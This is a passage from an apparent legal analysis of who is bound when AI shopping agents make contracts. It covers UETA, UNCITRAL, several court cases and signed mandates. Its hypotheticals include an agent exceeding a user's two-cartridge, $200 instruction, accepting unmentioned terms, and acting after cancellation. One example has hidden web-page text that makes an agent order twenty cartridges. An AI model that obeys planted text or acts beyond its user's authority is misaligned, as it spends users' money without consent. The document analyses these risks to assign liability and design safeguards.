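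This right covers only a person's own mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, not a mistake by the user's own AI agent. Under the drafters' comment, an error by an electronic agent is a "system error" that falls outside the right. An individual who mistypes an instruction to their own AI agent probably cannot use it either, because the error occurred in dealing with their own software and not the seller's. Even if a court extended the provision to cover AI agents, the right would often be unavailable, because a shop defeats it by giving the buyer's side an opportunity to correct the order, as a confirmation page does.

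Section 10(1) applies to machine errors only if the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting them. Suppose a manufacturer and its supplier both agree to check order quantities against a confirmation code. The manufacturer does so, but a transmission fault turns 100 parts into 1,000 and the supplier ships them without checking. If the check would have revealed the fault, the manufacturer can avoid the erroneous order. Consumers are much less likely to have such an agreement with a shop.

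Section 10(3) leaves other errors to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. The drafters cite the rule that one party's mistake can be a ground for avoiding a contract if that party did not bear the risk of it and the other had reason to know of it. The parties cannot agree to exclude section 10(2) or 10(3), so a shop's terms of service cannot remove the individual's right to correct an error or the reference to the law of mistake. If an AI agent misreads a price, whether its user can avoid the contract may therefore depend on what the seller knew or should have known.

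### Whose knowledge counts

That question is difficult when the seller also uses a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced it in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices automatically. On 19 April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside market prices and left it with very few orders. Its system wrongly classified some customers as short of collateral and began buying the cryptocurrency ether to close their positions. The best offers came from B2C2, whose software had fallen back on a default price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

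Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed orders irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew of the mistake. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

The majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had written the program and chosen the default price as a safeguard for times when the software lacked market data. The majority found that he had not expected it to take advantage of someone else's mistake, and Quoine lost on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he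 thought it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a serious error.

The majority's approach depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same result. It therefore made sense to ask what the programmer knew. An AI agent built on a language model may produce a price that no programmer considered, and the people who trained the model usually work for the provider, so their knowledge would be a poor substitute for the user's. A court could instead examine what the user knew when assigning the task, but that knowledge might have little bearing on a price the software produced an hour later.

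UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind to its Model Law. One suggestion was to infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because countries' existing requirements vary so much.

Its optional article 8 deals with unexpected actions in another way. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

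- The person to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

The second condition protects sellers from surprises they could not have noticed. It also resembles Mance's approach, because a court can apply it by asking what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known. A price 250 times the market rate would be strong evidence that the condition was met. But article 8 might not have helped Quoine's customers, because it applies only "unless otherwise agreed", and B2C2 could have pointed to the term making completed orders irreversible.

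Article 8 is optional because opinion was divided during the drafting. Some thought that existing law could deal with unexpected actions and that a special rule might interfere with it. Others thought a special rule would fill gaps in some countries' laws. The article also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same contract law whatever medium the parties use, because it would give the user of software a defence that someone who made the same deal by hand might not have.

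### Responsibility for what software tells customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the difference, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that stated the correct policy.

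British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required it to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. It did not hold that the chatbot had made or changed a contract. The decision is good evidence that a business will struggle to blame its software for a false statement, but weaker evidence about whether software can commit a buyer to a purchase. It also does not bind courts, even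 in British Columbia.

### User or provider: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The most important American decision on AI agents so far concerns access to computers. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for users. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on both the user and Perplexity (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

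In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute, both of which target unauthorised access to computers. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered users' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission.

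On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that it was probably the user who had "accessed" Amazon's computers when asking the Assistant to act there. The court reasoned that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company lost after using its customers' Facebook accounts with their permission, because Comet's users had reached Amazon through their own computers. The result could therefore differ for an AI agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers.

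This reasoning closely resembles the tool rule, and a seller suing a user would cite it, but it does not settle whether a purchase binds the user. The judges were interpreting the word "access" in a statute, and a person can access a shop's website without agreeing to buy anything. They were also deciding whether the user or Perplexity was responsible, whereas a user who disowns an order may argue that nobody agreed to it. McCarthy notes their concern that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution. They relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. No such rule favours either side in a contract dispute.

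The procedural stage also limits the decision, because the court was predicting from the evidence so far whether Amazon would succeed. It expressly declined to "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. Neither this case nor *Quoine* nor *Moffatt* was decided on whether an AI agent had authority to make a contract.

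A footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service with users. Treating the user as the one who acts may thus protect the provider but expose the user to liability, since a customer who sends an AI agent to a site that forbids such agents could be in breach of contract. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much providers do for their users. A provider that does enough could become the legally relevant actor, but Goldman points out that the court did not say how much is enough.

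On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon therefore still disputes the account of how the Assistant works on which the August decision depended.

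## What happens when an AI agent exceeds its instructions

The tool rule is harder to accept when software does something its user didn't want, such as buying the wrong quantity, agreeing to terms nobody mentioned, or continuing to act after the user has changed their mind.

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy two printer cartridges for at most $200, and a shop sells them at $90 each. The task could go wrong in several ways:

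- The AI agent buys two for $180 but accepts an arbitration clause along with them.
- It orders twenty for $1,800.
- It orders twenty because a web page contained hidden text telling it to.
- It buys two after the user has cancelled the task.

If the buyer were a human assistant, a court would compare each order with the assistant's actual authority. With an AI agent, the court would first have to decide where the agent's authority comes from.

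### What would count as authority

The prompt is the closest thing to express authority, and here it covers two cartridges and $200. Standing settings, such as a list of approved shops, resemble the general instructions an employer gives a new assistant. A spending limit shows what the user will tolerate but not what they want, since setting a monthly limit of $2,000 is not a request to spend $2,000.

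Technical permissions are the weakest evidence of authority. A user who stores a credit card in a browser makes it possible for the software to spend up to the card's limit but does not necessarily authorize it to, much as an employer who hands over the office keys does not necessarily authorize an assistant to enter every room. The sources of evidence can also conflict. If the settings allow $2,000 a month and the prompt allows $200, a human assistant would follow the prompt, because it is later and more specific.

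The main difficulty is that actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. An AI agent may generate a sentence such as "the user would prefer a bulk discount", but courts have no settled way of deciding whether that sentence reflects a belief. They also can't rely on the beliefs of the provider's staff, who knew nothing about the cartridges. To apply the doctrine to software, a court would need a substitute for reasonable belief.

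### Three substitutes for reasonable belief

Chopra and White's proposed substitute, instructions or permission plus the means to act, works well for the order of twenty cartridges. The software had the means to place the order, but the user asked for two. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, object that deciding whether software acted within its authority would probably require understanding its algorithms. That seems wrong for a numerical limit, because the court needs to know only what the user allowed, which is in the prompt, and what the software ordered.

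The test is less useful for the arbitration clause. The user neither permitted nor forbade accepting it, and the software could accept it by clicking a button. A court would have to decide what the instruction to buy cartridges implied, which previously depended on what the agent reasonably believed.

Another possibility is an objective standard, which Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin adopt in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). According to a summary by TinyFish, a company that builds AI web agents, they reason that contract law depends on what people outwardly show, not what they privately intend. On this view, a principal who uses an AI agent to make contracts cannot escape those contracts by claiming not to have known what the agent did.

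That standard is applied from the seller's point of view, so a court can use it to decide whether the seller has a contract, but not whether the AI agent exceeded its instructions. The user's claim against the provider depends on whether it did. A court could decide this by asking what a reasonable human assistant would have understood from the same prompt and settings. Agency law already interprets instructions this way when the legal agent does not know what the principal meant, but it also requires that the agent actually believed the instructions had that meaning. The court would have to drop that requirement for AI agents.

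The third substitute comes from engineering. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with value alignment, the practice of making software act on what its user wants even when the instructions are incomplete. The comparison is a good one, because an AI agent told to buy cartridges must work out which terms are acceptable, just as a human assistant told to send an urgent document must work out which couriers are acceptable. But Riedl and Desai also find that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with.

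In their 2026 article, Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents. They use it instead to specify the harms engineers should prevent and the goals they should meet. Value alignment therefore describes how an AI agent ought to behave. A court could not use it by itself to decide whether a particular order was authorised, because how well an agent is aligned does not determine whether a given purchase is good. Alignment is more likely to matter legally as evidence of whether the provider took care. Desai and Riedl also propose using explanations to help users prevent mistakes as well as correct them. In the cartridge example, a message reading "twenty cartridges, $1,800, disputes go to arbitration" would let the user stop the order before it reached the shop.

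### The four orders compared

The table gives the likely result of each order. "Settled" means the result follows directly from an existing rule. In the two columns on authority, it means settled for a human assistant, because applying those rules to software would be new.

| | Tool rule | Objective intention | Actual authority | Apparent authority | UNCITRAL Model Law, where enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
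| Two for $180, with an arbitration clause | Purchase binds (settled); clause binds if it would bind a person who clicked (inference) | Purchase binds (settled); clause binds if the shop presented it fairly (inference) | Covers the purchase (settled); probably covers a clause limited to it (inference) | Needed only if actual authority does not cover the clause (settled) | Purchase is the user's (settled); clause probably is too (inference) |
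| Twenty for $1,800 | Binds, unless the shop had reason to know of the mistake (inference) | Binds if the order looked ordinary (inference) | None (settled) | Only if the user led the shop to trust such orders (settled) | Order is the user's (settled); optional article 8 may excuse the user if the shop should have known it was unexpected (settled) |
| Twenty, because of hidden text | Probably binds if the shop is innocent (inference) | Probably binds if the shop is innocent (inference) | None (settled) | Only if the user led an innocent shop to trust such orders (settled) | Order is probably the user's (inference) |
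| Two for $180, after cancellation | Probably binds (inference) | Binds if the shop had no reason to know (inference) | Ends on notice (settled); what counts as notice to software is open (inference) | Can outlast the cancellation (settled) | Order is probably the user's (inference) |

The arbitration clause resembles the one in the first-edition books example, except that it concerns only the purchase. A human assistant who had to accept the clause to buy the cartridges would probably have implied authority to accept it. The case for authority would be weaker if the clause were optional or also covered unrelated claims against the shop.

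The rules differ most on the order for twenty. A human assistant would have no actual authority for it, so the shop would have to prove apparent authority or some other ground. Under the tool rule, the shop starts with a contract and the user has to find a defence, most likely mistake. Seng and Tan discuss *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com*, a Singapore case in which a website automatically accepted orders for laser printers at prices far too low. The automatic replies formed contracts, but the court set them aside because of the seller's mistake. An order for twenty cartridges at the normal price would probably not alert a shop that supplies offices to a mistake, so the defence would often fail.

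Stern and Greenwood are more optimistic about the consumer's position. They read UETA's rule on errors as allowing customers to reverse mistaken transactions despite the provider's disclaimers. But the rule probably does not cover mistakes by the user's own AI agent, so consumers should not count on it. Their advice to providers, to build in ways to prevent and correct errors, is sound.

The hidden instructions are the hardest case for the tool rule. A thief's order with a stolen password is not the account holder's act, but here the user's own software placed the order from the user's own account. The user could argue that whoever wrote the hidden text had taken control of the tool, as if a stranger had sat down at the user's computer. The shop could reply that the user chose to send software onto the open web, where such text is a known risk. If the shop itself planted the text, it should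 lose under every rule, because it would know that the user had not agreed and would be profiting from its own fraud.

This problem was foreseeable when UETA was written. TinyFish reports that a 1999 working-group memorandum urged the drafters to treat an electronic agent's operations as the user's acts, but to keep defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final Act does not list these defences. A shop could argue from this omission that the drafters rejected them, but the evidence is weak because the Act leaves most questions of attribution to other law.

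Agency law would resolve the hijacked order more simply. Actual authority must come from the principal's own manifestations, and the instruction to buy twenty came from a web page, so the AI agent would have no actual authority to buy them. The agent is like the bicycle shop assistant who read in a magazine that employers like coffee.

Under agency law, the result for the cancelled task would depend on when the AI agent had notice. The user might press "cancel" at noon, the provider's server receive the message a second later, and the software complete a purchase already in progress before processing the message. UETA treats an electronic message as received when it enters the recipient's system in a form the system can process, even if no individual knows about it. By analogy, authority should end when the message reaches the server. The user would then bear the risk of cancelling too late,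 and the provider's failure to act on a cancellation would not extend the software's authority.

### Could apparent authority protect the seller?

Even if the AI agent had no actual authority, the shop may have had good reason to trust it. Mik reports that DeMott suggests apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone holds out a tool that is not a person in dealings with third parties. The doctrine is attractive because a shop cannot see the user's prompt or tell whether the software is working properly. It would prevent the user from relying on a private instruction that the shop could not have discovered.

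Mik objects that apparent authority may be redundant, because if the AI agent is a tool, its user is liable anyway. Mik also argues that the doctrine requires the third party to perceive two entities, a principal and someone acting for the principal. Mik doubts that a customer dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal likewise treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. The requirement is harder to meet if the software runs invisibly in the background, or if two AI agents deal with each other and no human perceives anything.

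The second objection is strongest for software that a business puts on its own site. A buyer's AI agent can look more like a separate entity, for example if it identifies itself to the shop as an assistant acting for a named customer. But the shop would still need to rely on something the user said or did. The software's own announcement would not be enough, just as Arillotta's statements about Recovery Express were not. A history of similar orders that the user had paid for would be better evidence.

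Mik's first objection is convincing as long as courts apply the tool rule strictly. If they began to excuse users from unauthorised orders, apparent authority would become useful, because courts could use it to identify the sellers who deserved protection. A shop that had supplied the user with twenty cartridges every month could keep its contract, but one that had never dealt with the user probably could not.

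### Who bears the loss?

The party bound to the shop may not be the one who finally pays. Chopra and White noted in a 2004 paper that a user bound under the tool rule could often recover the loss from the software's designer. If the software were a legal agent but not a legal person, the user could disown an unauthorised order, and the third party might have a claim only against the designer.

Their 2011 book added three categories of error, which Pagallo (2013) quotes at length in *The Laws of Robots*. In a specification error, the software correctly applies rules that the principal got wrong, as when a user types 20 instead of 2. In an induction error, software with some discretion looks at contracts the principal has accepted and wrongly infers that the principal would accept another. For example, an AI agent might conclude from a user's bulk purchases of paper that the user would welcome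 twenty cartridges. In a malfunction, a software or hardware fault prevents the principal's rules from producing the intended result, as when the user enters 2 but a fault changes it to 20.

Chopra and White wanted the loss to fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Rasmusen (2004) had already used the same principle to explain when human agents bind their principals. For a user who relies on software that another company operates, such as eBay's automatic bidding system, Chopra and White reached these results:

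- The user should normally bear specification errors.
- The company operating the software should normally bear induction errors, because it controls the design.
- The third party should often bear malfunctions, because other signs may make the error obvious to it.

They criticised the tool rule for making the user primarily liable for all three.

Seng and Tan reply that the criticism holds only if there is one piece of software. An eBay auction involves at least three: the seller's, the bidder's and eBay's. If each is the tool of the party using it, the seller and the bidder bear their own specification and induction errors, while eBay bears malfunctions because it developed and operates the whole system. On this view, the tool rule already gives sensible results, so there is no need to treat software as a legal agent.

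The reply works for malfunctions but not for induction errors. Seng and Tan's examples of a bidder's errors, entering the wrong maximum bid and choosing the wrong auctioneer, are human mistakes. An AI agent that decides by itself that its user would like a bulk discount makes a different kind of error, one the user had little chance to prevent. Chopra and White have the better argument here, since the provider can test how the software draws inferences and make it check the basket against the prompt.

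The paper's view of who should bear the loss from a malfunction is less persuasive in the cartridge example. That view depends on the error being obvious to the third party, but the shop has no reason to suspect an order for twenty cartridges at the usual price. The categories are also hard to apply to language models, because the same process produces good inferences, bad inferences and failures. The parties could argue about whether the extra eighteen cartridges were an induction error or a malfunction. The hidden web-page instructions don't fit neatly into either category, because the software followed rules that someone other than its user had written.

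Recovering the money from the provider may be difficult. Pagallo notes that the user would have to prove that the software had a defect while the manufacturer controlled it, and that the defect caused the loss. American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses, such as the price of unwanted cartridges, so the user would usually have to rely on the contract with the provider. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that because users are expected to supervise AI agents without the means to do it well, they may become "liability sponges" who absorb responsibility for failures that others helped cause.

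Some businesses accept the loss. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. The entrepreneur honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. Honouring the quotes may be cheaper than a lawsuit when the error is small, but it leaves open whether the business was legally bound by them.

### Mandates, spending caps and machine-readable terms

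Technical measures can prevent some of these disputes and change the evidence in others. The simplest is a spending cap, such as a $200 limit on a payment card. This would block the payment of $1,800 but not necessarily prevent the contract. If the shop accepts the order before charging the card, without knowing about the cap, it could still claim the price. A cap on each transaction also would not stop the software from placing ten orders of $180. Pagallo's proposed "digital *peculium*", modelled on the fund that a Roman slave could use in business, would set aside a fixed fund to meet the obligations that software creates. This would protect the user from ruin and give the other party something to claim against.

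A signed mandate is more informative. The user signs a digital record with a secret key. The record might state that the AI agent may buy two cartridges for at most $200 before Friday. The shop's computer checks the signature and the limits before accepting the order. If the system works, the signature shows that someone with the user's key approved those words and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the user read them. If the AI agent drafted the mandate and wrote $2,000 by mistake, and the user signed without looking, the shop would still have strong evidence that the user approved the $2,000 limit.

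A mandate also gives the shop a manifestation that comes from the user, which CSX lacked in its case against Recovery Express. But the mandate limits what the shop can reasonably believe. A shop that has seen a limit of two cartridges cannot plausibly claim it thought the user wanted twenty. It would have no apparent authority to rely on, it would struggle under the objective theory, and it would have reason to know of the mistake under the tool rule. The mandate would also protect the user this way if hidden text caused the order, as long as the text could not trigger a new signature too.

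Google DeepMind has proposed a more detailed version. According to Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, its "Delegation Capability Tokens" would state what authority is permitted at each boundary in an AI agent's plan. The permission would come from the task above it, not from the wording of a request. If the main AI agent passed the cartridge purchase to a second one, the second could not get a larger budget than the first.

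Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. For example, an employee with a valid company key might sign a mandate for a purchase they had no power to make. The signature would be genuine, but the shop would still need the ordinary law of agency to hold the company to the order. A mandate can also be out of date, so in the case of the cancelled task, the shop would have to check at the moment of sale whether the user had withdrawn the mandate.

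Measures such as the American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol (June 2026) address the arbitration clause by making terms machine-readable. If software can reliably process a shop's published terms, an AI agent can compare them with the user's settings and reject any clause the user has ruled out. The shop also gains a record that it presented the terms, which helps it show fair notice. But presenting a clause to software does not prove that the user allowed the software to accept it. Proving that would require a mandate that covers legal terms as well as price and quantity.

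The parties can also allocate the loss by contract in advance, which FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* suggests doing while the market works out who should bear it. The article separates disputes about what a user authorised from cases in which the user never delegated the relevant authority, which it would treat as fraud or stolen credentials. A provider could, for example, promise to refund anything its AI agent buys beyond a signed mandate. The user would then pay for the two cartridges they asked for, and the provider would pay for the other eighteen.
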